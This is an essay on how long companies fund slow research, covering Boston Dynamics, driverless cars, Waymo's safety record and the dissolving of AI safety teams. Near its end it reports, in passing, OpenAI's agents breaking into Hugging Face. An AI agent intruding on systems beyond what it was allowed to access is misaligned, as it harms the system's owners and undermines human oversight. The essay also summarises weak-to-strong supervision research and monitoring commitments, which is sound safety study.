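Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, took control of Boston Dynamics in 2021. It paid about $880 million for an 80% stake, which valued the company at about $1.1 billion, according to Slashdot's *Hyundai Takes Full Control of Boston Dynamics As SoftBank Exits*.

Boston Dynamics has lost money ever since. KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*, a Reuters story from September 2026, put its losses from 2021 to 2025 at nearly 1.7 trillion won, or about $1.26 billion. The 2025 loss alone was 528.4 billion won, about $390 million, which is more than two and a half times the value of all the company's defence contracts between 2000 and 2020, without adjusting for inflation. These losses show how much the owners were prepared to pay to keep the company going, but they don't measure research spending, because they include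 the cost of making and selling robots.

Hyundai plans to use Atlas robots in its own car plants, a use Google didn't have. *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hyundai would take all of the near-term output. If a robot makes a car plant cheaper to run, Hyundai keeps the saving, so it can capture more of the return from Atlas than Google could.

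Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, also has a large personal stake in Boston Dynamics. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*, expected Chung's holding to rise from 22.6% to 25% after SoftBank left. 설 (2026), in *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯*, put his total investment at around 800 billion won, or nearly $600 million. A stock market listing could also help Chung complete the leadership succession at the family-led group, according to 이데일리's *보스턴다이나믹스 완전 자회사化…정의선 두 가지 셈법* (2026). Unlike Rosenberg, who had none of his own money at stake, Chung would give up a possible fortune if he ended his support for slow research.

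Boston Dynamics presented the production Atlas at a trade show in Las Vegas in January 2026, where an engineer controlled it remotely. *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) reports that Hyundai plans to have Atlas sorting parts at its Georgia plant in 2028 and assembling them from 2030. Hyundai also wants a factory that can build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries will test Atlas in its production in 2027, according to *현대차 보스턴다이나믹스, 반도체 공장에 '아틀라스' 투입…내년 현장 테스트* (이, 2026).

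Some investors doubt the timetable. Kim Hyun-su, a fund manager in Seoul, told Reuters that making robots dance is easier than making them carry heavy loads in a factory. A senior Hyundai executive said in the same story that listing Boston Dynamics in 2027 "won't be easy", and one analyst thought 2029 or 2030 was more likely. If Atlas starts sorting parts in 2028, fifteen years will have passed since Boston Dynamics unveiled the first version.

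### What the last shares were worth

When SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics in 2021, it kept a put option, the right to sell Hyundai its remaining shares if the company did not list in the United States. It used the option in July 2026 to sell its last 9.65%.

Stanciuc gave the price as $325 million and Nam as about 500 billion won, or roughly $370 million. A later filing by Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company, supports the lower figure. Glovis paid 46.5 billion won for another 1.08% of Boston Dynamics, according to *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Byun, 2026). At that rate, SoftBank's whole stake would have cost about 415 billion won, or $310 million.

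These prices imply a far lower value for the company than analysts have estimated.

| Basis | Value of all of Boston Dynamics |
|---|---|
| Glovis's payment for 1.08% | 4.3 trillion won |
| $325 million for 9.65% | 4.5 trillion won |
| 500 billion won for 9.65% | 5.2 trillion won |
| Market value in July 2026, according to Lee | about 30 trillion won |
| Market estimates cited by Samsung Securities | 50 to 100 trillion won |
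| IBK Securities' forecast for 2030 | 141 trillion won |

Even the lowest estimate is about six times the highest value implied by the sale. Ordinary impatience cannot explain this gap, because an investor who fully believed IBK's forecast would have to discount the future at about 140% a year to value the company at only 4.3 trillion won in 2026.

The terms of the option may explain much of it. *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목* (양, 2026) reports that Hyundai had the right to buy the shares during the month after SoftBank's option expired, so SoftBank may have had little chance of keeping them. SoftBank was also selling other holdings to concentrate on OpenAI, in which it had invested about $64 billion. The price is therefore a poor guide to what Boston Dynamics is worth. The analysts' estimates are not much better, because they depend on large future sales of a robot that has yet to do regular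 factory work.

SoftBank earned little by keeping a stake in Boston Dynamics. The 20% it kept in 2021 was worth about $220 million at Hyundai's purchase price. Hyundai then invested more in Boston Dynamics, which reduced SoftBank's share to 9.65%. If SoftBank invested nothing more and received $325 million for its stake, it earned about 8% a year over five years, roughly half the return required by the impatient company in the earlier example. SoftBank had a contract with a single buyer, whereas early investors in SSI could hope to sell their shares to the highest bidder.

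### What happened to the research on balance

None of the three owners stopped the research on balance and falls, which was the work most relevant to safety. Under Google, Atlas became able to get up after being knocked over. It also became lighter, going from 330 pounds in the first version to about 180 in the 2016 version. The energy of a fall is proportional to the robot's weight, so the 2016 version would hit the ground, or a person, with a little over half the energy if it fell from the same height.

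The research did change direction. DARPA had wanted robots for battlefields and wrecked power stations, where nobody can prepare the ground. SoftBank and Hyundai wanted machines for warehouses and factories, where the floor is flat and managers can keep people out of the way. Companies can make a robot safe enough for those places without solving the harder problem of how it should behave in a crowd or a family kitchen.

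Hyundai also funded more general work. In 2022, Hyundai and Boston Dynamics committed more than $400 million to a new research institute under Raibert, The Robot Report reported. The sum was nearly three times the value of all the defence contracts. Raibert promised "sustained funding" for fundamental problems and robots that would be "safer working with people", according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai to set up Robot AI research institute in US*. Ethics and policy was one of the institute's four areas of work. The institute, later renamed the RAI Institute, has also worked with Boston Dynamics to train Atlas by *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot improves by trial and error.

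The institute is the best evidence in this history that a company will pay for basic research on robots. But Hyundai may already have given it up. *현대차그룹, 상용로봇 중심 재편 완료…아틀라스 첫 반도체 고객 맞았다* (이데일리, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hyundai finished reorganising its robotics business around commercial robots and sold its stake in an advanced-research company. The description fits the RAI Institute. If that is the company Hyundai sold, it backed the institute's basic research for a little over four years, compared with the three and a half that Google owned Boston Dynamics. The institute could still do well under a new owner, as Boston Dynamics did.

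Boston Dynamics itself still does some research that isn't meant to become a product. In November 2026 it released a video of a wheeled Atlas that could balance on one wheel and spin 360 degrees in the air. The company called the robot an experimental platform that it would not sell, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026).

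Outsiders have learned less from this work than they might have because Boston Dynamics has usually shown its progress in videos and published few scientific papers. A rival who watches Atlas recover from a shove learns that it can be done, but not how. DARPA lent robots to universities and supported a free simulator, and so spread more of the knowledge it paid for.

### The three views and this case

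Boston Dynamics' survival supports the case for private funding. Two buyers came forward when owners wanted to sell, and Hyundai has absorbed losses far larger than the Pentagon's contracts. Honda also began research on walking robots in 1986 and funded it for more than thirty years without selling its humanoid, Asimo, which makes it hard to argue that only a government would have funded the early work. But Honda stopped developing Asimo in 2018, the same year that Alphabet closed Schaft.

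The case for public funding is stronger for the early years. Google, SoftBank and Hyundai all bought a company that already had working robots, after DARPA had taken the risk of funding them before anyone knew whether they could work. Public money also helped people with no stake in the company, such as the university teams that borrowed Atlas. But the government did not rescue either company when Google lost interest, and Boston Dynamics did not need a rescue.

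No donor or mission-bound company took part. Chung comes closest to a patient individual with his own money, but he stands to make a lot of money if Boston Dynamics succeeds.

Boston Dynamics was also unusually easy to sell. Millions of people had watched its videos, and its research produced machines a buyer could imagine using in a warehouse. A team that had spent ten years measuring how badly a falling robot injures people would have had much less to show a potential buyer.

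## Who quit and who stayed in driverless cars and other robots

Driverless cars allow a broader comparison than the sales of Boston Dynamics. Google, Uber, Ford, Volkswagen, Apple and General Motors (GM) all funded work on driverless cars in the same years, and all but Google pulled out of their projects. Much of that work was development, but it depended on research into how a machine can recognise a person and predict where she will walk.

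### The DARPA Grand Challenges

Many of the engineers behind these projects first met at public contests. In March 2004 DARPA, the military agency that had funded Boston Dynamics' early robots, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after just over seven miles, and no one won the $1 million prize. In a second race in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford University team led by Sebastian Thrun won the $2 million prize.

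The lasers on Stanford's car could map the ground only close to the car, which limited how fast it could safely go. The team's software therefore noted the colour of the ground that the lasers had found drivable and searched the camera image for similar ground farther ahead.

The last race, in 2007, took place on a disused air force base, where the vehicles had to deal with traffic and obey California's driving rules. Carnegie Mellon won and Stanford came second. Car companies were already involved. GM sponsored the winning team and Volkswagen supported Stanford's.

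Thrun started Google's driverless car project in 2009 and recruited Chris Urmson, who had been Carnegie Mellon's technical leader. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which bought Uber's driverless car unit. Bryan Salesky, another member of the Carnegie Mellon team, worked at Google and then co-founded Argo AI. Kyle Vogt, who had worked on an entry for the first race as a student, co-founded Cruise. Another entrant, David Hall, later sold a spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers used.

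DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes over the three races and gave 11 teams in the last one up to $1 million each. These payments total less than 0.2% of what Cruise alone later lost. Companies might have pursued driverless cars without the races, since GM and Volkswagen were interested by 2007. But DARPA paid for the attempt in 2004, when no entrant could cover a tenth of the course, and it brought together people whom companies later competed to hire.

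### Four exits

| Project and owner | Money | Exit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technologies Group (Uber) | About $2.5 billion spent | Sold to Aurora, December 2020 | Aurora could deliver the technology sooner |
| Argo AI (Ford and Volkswagen) | About $3.6 billion committed | Closed, October 2022 | Ford: profits were far off, and driver assistance was achievable sooner |
| Apple's car | More than $10 billion spent | Cancelled, February 2024 | None in public |
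| Cruise (GM) | More than $10 billion lost | Funding ended, December 2024 | Time and money needed to expand, and growing competition |

These sums are only roughly comparable. The figures for Uber and Apple come from press reports, and Argo's includes $1.6 billion for a business that Volkswagen contributed instead of cash. Reports also differ on how much GM invested in Cruise. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put the investment at more than $10 billion. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* put it at $2.4 billion, and reported that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, against revenue of less than $500 million. Other investors, including Honda and SoftBank, covered part of the losses.

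Uber's sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora comes closest to the orderly transfer that supporters of private funding would expect. Toyota, the parts maker DENSO and a SoftBank fund had invested $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), a law firm that advised Toyota. The sale valued it at $4 billion, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Uber received no cash and invested $400 million in Aurora in return for 26% of the combined company, so it paid Aurora to take over the work while keeping a share of any profit. Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025.

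Ford gave the clearest example of a company rejecting research because it would take too long. "Profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off," its chief executive, Jim Farley, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022). He added that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. If every carmaker reasoned that way, there would be nobody to buy it from. Ford also told investors that the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion in such cars and that no one had found a profitable business model at scale (Equibles transcript, 2022).

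Ford and Volkswagen owned equal stakes in Argo, and each had been willing to pay as long as the other did. When Ford decided to leave, Volkswagen left too, which ended a project that employed about 2,000 people. This is the problem of critical mass that Kealey and Ricketts described.

Apple could have afforded to continue its car project alone. It had funded the project for ten years and made a profit of $97 billion in the financial year before it cancelled the car. Press accounts described frequent changes of leader and of plan, from a vehicle with no steering wheel to one that would only assist its driver. Apple gave no public explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lost patience or concluded that the car would never be good enough.

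GM bought Cruise in 2016 to counter the threat from Alphabet, Apple and Uber, according to Automotive World. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, resigned the next month.

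When GM ended Cruise's funding fourteen months after the accident, it did not mention the accident. It cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). The accident had still added delay and expense, because Cruise had to keep paying its engineers while its cars were off the road. To that extent, an unsafe product cost its maker money, but a state regulator took the cars off the road, and customers had little to do with it.

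### What became of the staff, code and data

The companies that quit wasted less of their engineers' expertise than the closures suggest, although many had to work on something else. Most of Uber's team joined Aurora. Autocar's *Ford loses $827m after closure of self-driving start-up* reported that Ford hired Argo engineers to work on driver assistance. By March 2023, Ford had put about 550 of them into a new subsidiary. Argo's founders started a company to build driverless trucks with money from SoftBank. Apple moved many of its car engineers to AI projects. GM dismissed about half of Cruise's remaining staff in early 2025, but later that year it tried to rehire some of them to work on a system that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

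Driver assistance poses a different safety problem from full automation. The car doesn't have to cope with everything itself, but it depends on a person who may have stopped paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded group that runs crash tests, warned in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Engineers who moved from Argo to Ford could use much of what they knew about detecting pedestrians, but Ford no longer needed them to work out how a car can manage with nobody watching.

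Companies usually kept their code secret. The engineer Anthony Levandowski left Google's project, later renamed Waymo, for a start-up that Uber soon bought. Waymo accused him of taking about 14,000 files, sued Uber in 2017, and settled for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Kealey and Ricketts were right that knowledge moves with people, but the companies that own it may sue to stop that.

Before it shut down, Argo released recordings from its cars' sensors, with maps and labels, and researchers still use them to test methods for tracking vehicles and predicting their movements. Waymo has released data for non-commercial research since 2019. Apple published very little. The main exception was a 2017 paper by two of its researchers on VoxelNet, a neural network that finds cars and pedestrians in laser measurements. Other laboratories built on the design, and one of its inventors later joined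 Waymo.

The public learned most about safety from investigations of accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's programmers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the agency published its findings, any competitor could check its own software for the same faults.

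Cruise released a consultant's technical report on its accident in January 2024, after losing its permits. The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, when it should have stayed where it was.

After more than $10 billion of losses at Cruise, outsiders still do not know whether its cars were more or less dangerous than human drivers. IIHS counted 50 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not disclose how many miles its cars had driven without a human driver.

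### Waymo

Google funded its driverless cars by itself for eleven years and had spent about $1.1 billion by the end of 2015. It made the project a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Outside investors first joined in March 2020, in a round that eventually reached $3 billion (Waymo, *T. Rowe Price, Perry Creek Capital, Fidelity, and others join first round*, 2020). Waymo raised another $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024. Fortune (2024) described the outside money as a way for Alphabet to hedge its risk.

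The biggest funding round came in February 2026, when Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Alphabet was to supply $13 billion of this, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Waymo had given 20 million rides by then, but it still relied mainly on Alphabet, the owner that had started it. In October it also borrowed $5 billion.

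Waymo has published more evidence about its safety than the companies that quit. Its comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer crashes. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

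To make the comparison fair, Waymo raised the human rate to account for unreported crashes. It assumed that the police never hear about 32% of the crashes in which human drivers injure someone. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo also adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

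IIHS reached a similar result with its own method. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and removed duplicates and trivial incidents. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

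Waymo's analysis also gives a rough measure of the spillovers. The crashes avoided included 87 that would have injured pedestrians and 56 that would have injured cyclists. Those people paid Waymo nothing, although its investors benefit indirectly, because a company that injures few people is more likely to keep its permits.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had serious trouble. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second such pause of the year.

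The company has also issued several recalls, as CBT News noted. One, in December 2025, followed reports that its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A car can pass many school buses illegally before it hits a child, so injury rates may not reveal the fault until a child has been hurt.

### Why Waymo lasted

Alphabet could afford the losses more easily than GM. Its "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That reduced Alphabet's operating profit by about 5%, to $40.6 billion. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, which reduced GM's adjusted operating profit by about 18%. However, Apple gave up even though it was as rich as Alphabet.

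Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so other shareholders cannot force them to close Waymo. This helps explain how Waymo could survive, but not why the founders wanted to keep it, since they also controlled Google when it sold Boston Dynamics. The Ford family holds 40% of the votes at Ford, yet Argo still closed.

The companies differ more clearly in their timing. Google began seven years before GM bought Cruise and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year Uber left. When rising interest rates made investors more cautious in 2022, Waymo already had working taxis and several billion dollars from its first two funding rounds. Ford had to decide that autumn whether to keep paying for a company that was further from making money than Waymo was.

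Waymo's lead may also have led other companies to quit. GM gave competition as one of its reasons for leaving, and a company that expects to come second in an expensive market has good reason to stop. If that is why GM left, its exit is weak evidence about its patience. The exit may have been good for society if engineers who had been repeating Waymo's work moved on to something more useful, but two companies working separately might have found different faults.

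A good safety record protected Waymo from the kind of crisis that hit Uber and Cruise. Luck played some part, since a single rare accident did most of the damage in each case. The owners' haste also contributed. Uber had cut the number of people supervising each test car from two to one before Herzberg's death, and GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Waymo expanded more slowly for most of its history, which was easier because Alphabet did not need the revenue. Alphabet's patience is therefore partly a cause of Waymo's safety record, and that record in turn gave Alphabet a reason to stay patient.

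### OpenAI, Everyday Robots and iRobot

Driverless cars at least had an obvious market. Companies working on general-purpose robots had a harder time predicting what they would sell.

OpenAI's robotics team taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019. The team trained the controller in a simulation and kept randomly changing conditions such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers. The controller learned to cope with unexpected conditions, so it also worked on a real hand, although it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. This technique, *domain randomisation*, is now a common way to train robots to walk and keep their balance.

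OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, explained that progress was easier in fields with more data. The team's members moved to other work inside the company, and their papers and some of their software remained public. OpenAI began hiring roboticists again in 2024, when investors were putting large sums into humanoid robots. A nonprofit with a mission controlled OpenAI throughout, but that did not protect slow research either. The mission may even have favoured the closure, because OpenAI wanted to build general AI by whatever route looked fastest.

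Alphabet's Everyday Robots built one-armed machines on wheels that wiped tables and sorted rubbish in Google's offices. Alphabet closed it in early 2023 while cutting 12,000 jobs, and Google's research division took over some of the staff and technology. Over 17 months, 13 of the robots had recorded about 130,000 examples of tasks such as opening drawers and picking up cans. Google released the data, which became part of a larger collection to which 21 institutions contributed. The recordings can help train robots to handle objects, but they are much less useful for studying how a robot might injure the person next to it.

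Regulators contributed to the decline of iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Three roboticists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company in 1990, and military contracts, including some from DARPA, paid for much of its early work. In 2022, Amazon agreed to buy it for $1.7 billion. The European Commission objected that Amazon could make it harder for competitors to sell vacuum cleaners through its online shop, and the companies abandoned the deal in January 2024.

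iRobot immediately cut 31% of its staff and suspended work on everything except floor cleaning, including a robotic lawnmower. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots, took it over. A private buyer had been willing to pay for iRobot, so its collapse is poor evidence that investors are impatient. Amazon might have closed the same projects, of course. But a government that blocks such a sale to protect competition can also cut off money for research, and the European Commission had no duty to replace it.

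### Why neither the failures nor Waymo can settle the question

A long list of closures can make companies seem more short-sighted than they were. Suppose five companies each spend $10 billion, spread evenly over fifteen years, and each has a one-in-five chance of building a business worth $126 billion. On average, four will fail. If a company discounts the future at 10% a year, the project is a good investment, because the expected payoff is worth $6.0 billion today and the costs are worth $5.1 billion. At 15%, the expected payoff is worth $3.1 billion and the costs $3.9 billion, so the company should never have started. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so counting them doesn't show whether the companies chose well.

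Looking only at Waymo causes the opposite mistake. If the five companies' chances are independent, there is a 67% probability that at least one succeeds, and its owner will then look wise for having waited. Apple also waited ten years and has no car. Waymo hasn't yet proved itself commercially either, since Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes it, brought in $372 million in a quarter when the segment lost $2.05 billion. In 2023, Waymo also stopped developing driverless trucks to concentrate on taxis.

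The best-known projects are also a biased sample. They belonged to large companies that could announce a closure and find new jobs for many of their engineers. Budish and colleagues could estimate how many cancer trials were missing because doctors record how long patients survive, whether or not anyone tests a drug on them. Robotics has no similar records from which to estimate how much research companies never began.

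Starsky Robotics, one of the smaller driverless-vehicle companies, drove a truck on a public highway in Florida with nobody inside in 2019. It closed the next year after failing to raise more money. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote afterwards that investors had been more interested in new features than in the long effort to make the truck safe. Investors could see a new feature in a demonstration, but successful safety work gave them nothing unusual to see.

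## Does safety research last inside AI companies?

Starsky closed because investors would not pay for the slow work of making its truck safe. A safety team inside a rich AI company has less to fear from investors, but it depends on executives for its computers and often for permission to publish. Executives at other large companies gave up whole fields of research long before AI became a business, and economists have studied why.

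### The decline of corporate science

Bell Laboratories could employ physicists for decades because its parent, AT&T, held a telephone monopoly and could recover research costs from customers' bills. The US government broke up the monopoly in 1984, and in 1996 most of the laboratory went to a new equipment maker, Lucent. In 2008 Lucent's successor withdrew from basic physics, and *Nature* reported that only four scientists at the laboratory still worked on it.

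Science declined at other companies too. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) found that the number of papers published by scientists at large companies fell between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries. They also estimated that the contribution of science to a company's value dropped over the period, while that of patents held steady.

These companies' new patents cited scientific papers as often as before, so science was still useful to industry. Arora and colleagues did not think the main cause of the decline was that companies had started keeping their results secret. In an earlier draft, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi linked the decline to globalisation and to companies' narrower range of business. The second link fits Nelson's argument that a company with many products can use more of the unexpected results of basic research.

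Competition offers another explanation. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, traced which patents cited some 800,000 papers by American public companies. They treated a citation in the company's own patent as a sign that it had used the research, and a citation in a rival's patent as a sign that the knowledge had leaked. Companies did more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in a draft of the same study, reported that rivals' citations had grown faster than the companies' own.

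Suppose a study costs a company $10 million and adds $16 million to the profit from its own products, but each rival that uses the results reduces that profit by $2 million. The company comes out $2 million ahead if two rivals use the results and loses $2 million if four do. In Nelson's argument, the company fails to collect what others gain from its research. In this example, it also loses profit when rivals use the research, so the study becomes less attractive as rivals get better at using it.

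In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

Companies may lose less by publishing safety research than by publishing other research. If a rival uses a published method to prevent an accident, the company that published it loses no sales, and both may avoid the regulations that would have followed. But some safety methods, such as training from human feedback, also improve the rival's product. Companies have the least reason either to hide or to pay for safety results that have no commercial use.

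Companies moved into AI research despite the wider decline. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In AI, patent citations are also a poor guide to how rivals use research, because companies rely more on secrecy. The older record shows that corporate science can shrink while it is still useful, but we can't infer from it whether the same will happen to AI safety teams.

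### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control an AI more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years.

The team's best-known experiment used a weak AI model in place of a human supervisor. The researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label a set of problems, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. GPT-4 was more accurate than the weaker model. When the researchers adjusted the training to let GPT-4 favour its own answers over doubtful labels, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. People might therefore be able to train a model more capable than themselves, although it may have more difficulty overcoming their mistakes than those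 of a small model. OpenAI published the paper and the code.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Days later, ten months into the four-year programme, OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the remaining members across its research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised 20%.

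Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would soon have amounted to much less than it seemed, because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity the company already had and none of what it would buy later. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity.

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $1.6 billion in late 2023 to $3.4 billion by the middle of 2024, according to press reports, but during that time its main long-term safety team could not get the computing power it had been promised. This counts against the case for private funding, because if private money were enough, a safety team should gain resources as its company sells more. But the team may also have lost favour, whatever it was studying, because its leader, Sutskever, had voted to dismiss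 the chief executive, Altman, in November 2023. The research depended heavily on one person's standing, as Google's robotics work did on Andy Rubin's before he left.

Some of the work continued after the team disbanded. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead research on the same problem, and other laboratories could build on the published experiment. If Sutskever continued any of the work at SSI, the company has not published it.

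OpenAI lost many other safety researchers that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, or AI that can do most things people can) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate did not include everyone who worked on making OpenAI's existing products safer.

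### When a closed team's work continues

Several other teams closed or shrank with less public argument.

| Team | What the company did | Where the people went |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI (Meta) | Broke it up in November 2023 | Most joined the group building generative AI products |
| AGI Readiness (OpenAI) | Closed it in October 2024 | Most moved to other teams; its head, Miles Brundage, left and later founded an institute that promotes audits of AI companies |
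| FAIR (Meta) | Cut its staff in October 2025 but kept it open | Some joined or founded other companies |
| Mission Alignment (OpenAI) | Closed it in February 2026 | Six or seven people moved to other teams; its head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |

Mission Alignment mainly explained OpenAI's purpose to staff and the public, so closing it probably ended little research. Meta's decision is harder to judge. An engineer who checks whether a product treats some users unfairly may get more done in the group that builds it, because she can fix what she finds. But she will have less time for questions unrelated to any current product, such as how a much more capable model might hide its mistakes. Moving safety staff into product groups can therefore make the next release safer while ending the basic research.

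Brundage wrote that he left partly because OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. The closure moved some of his work from OpenAI to a nonprofit, where he could say more but had less access to unreleased models.

FAIR was a general research laboratory, not a safety team. Yann LeCun founded it for Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, and its researchers published widely and gave away much of their software, including PyTorch. PyTorch became a standard tool for building neural networks, and many safety researchers outside Meta use it. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared a new group that was building its most advanced models. Meta could afford FAIR but chose to spend its money elsewhere, including about $72 billion in capital spending that year, much of it on data centres.

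LeCun left soon afterwards and started a company to pursue his own approach to AI, which he thought Meta was neglecting. Investors gave it about $1 billion in March 2026. His case is evidence that a researcher whose employer loses interest can find another private backer. But LeCun had the advantages of a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and an approach that could lead to products, and few people who study how AI systems fail could raise as much.

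### Limits on publishing

A company can also keep a research team but withhold its findings. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers needed more approvals to publish. Staff said the company had blocked one paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with GPT-4 and another on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocked research on security flaws, and the company said it publishes hundreds of papers each year.

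Delaying publication is one way for a company to respond to the problem that Arora, Belenzon and Sheer described. If rivals have to wait six months for a result, Google loses less by funding the research, so the delay could help a project survive. Six months matters little for a finding that will take ten years to become useful. Blocking a paper does more damage, especially if it compares the safety of competing products, because customers and regulators have few other ways to learn how those products compare.

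In an earlier dispute at Google, in December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, refused to withdraw a paper about the dangers of large language models unless managers explained their objections. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. Gebru and her co-authors published the paper anyway, and a year later she opened an independent institute with $3.7 million from foundations. Donors filled a gap in this case, though on a very small scale compared with Google.

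### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

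David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Then OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

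The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI open to monitoring. The three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

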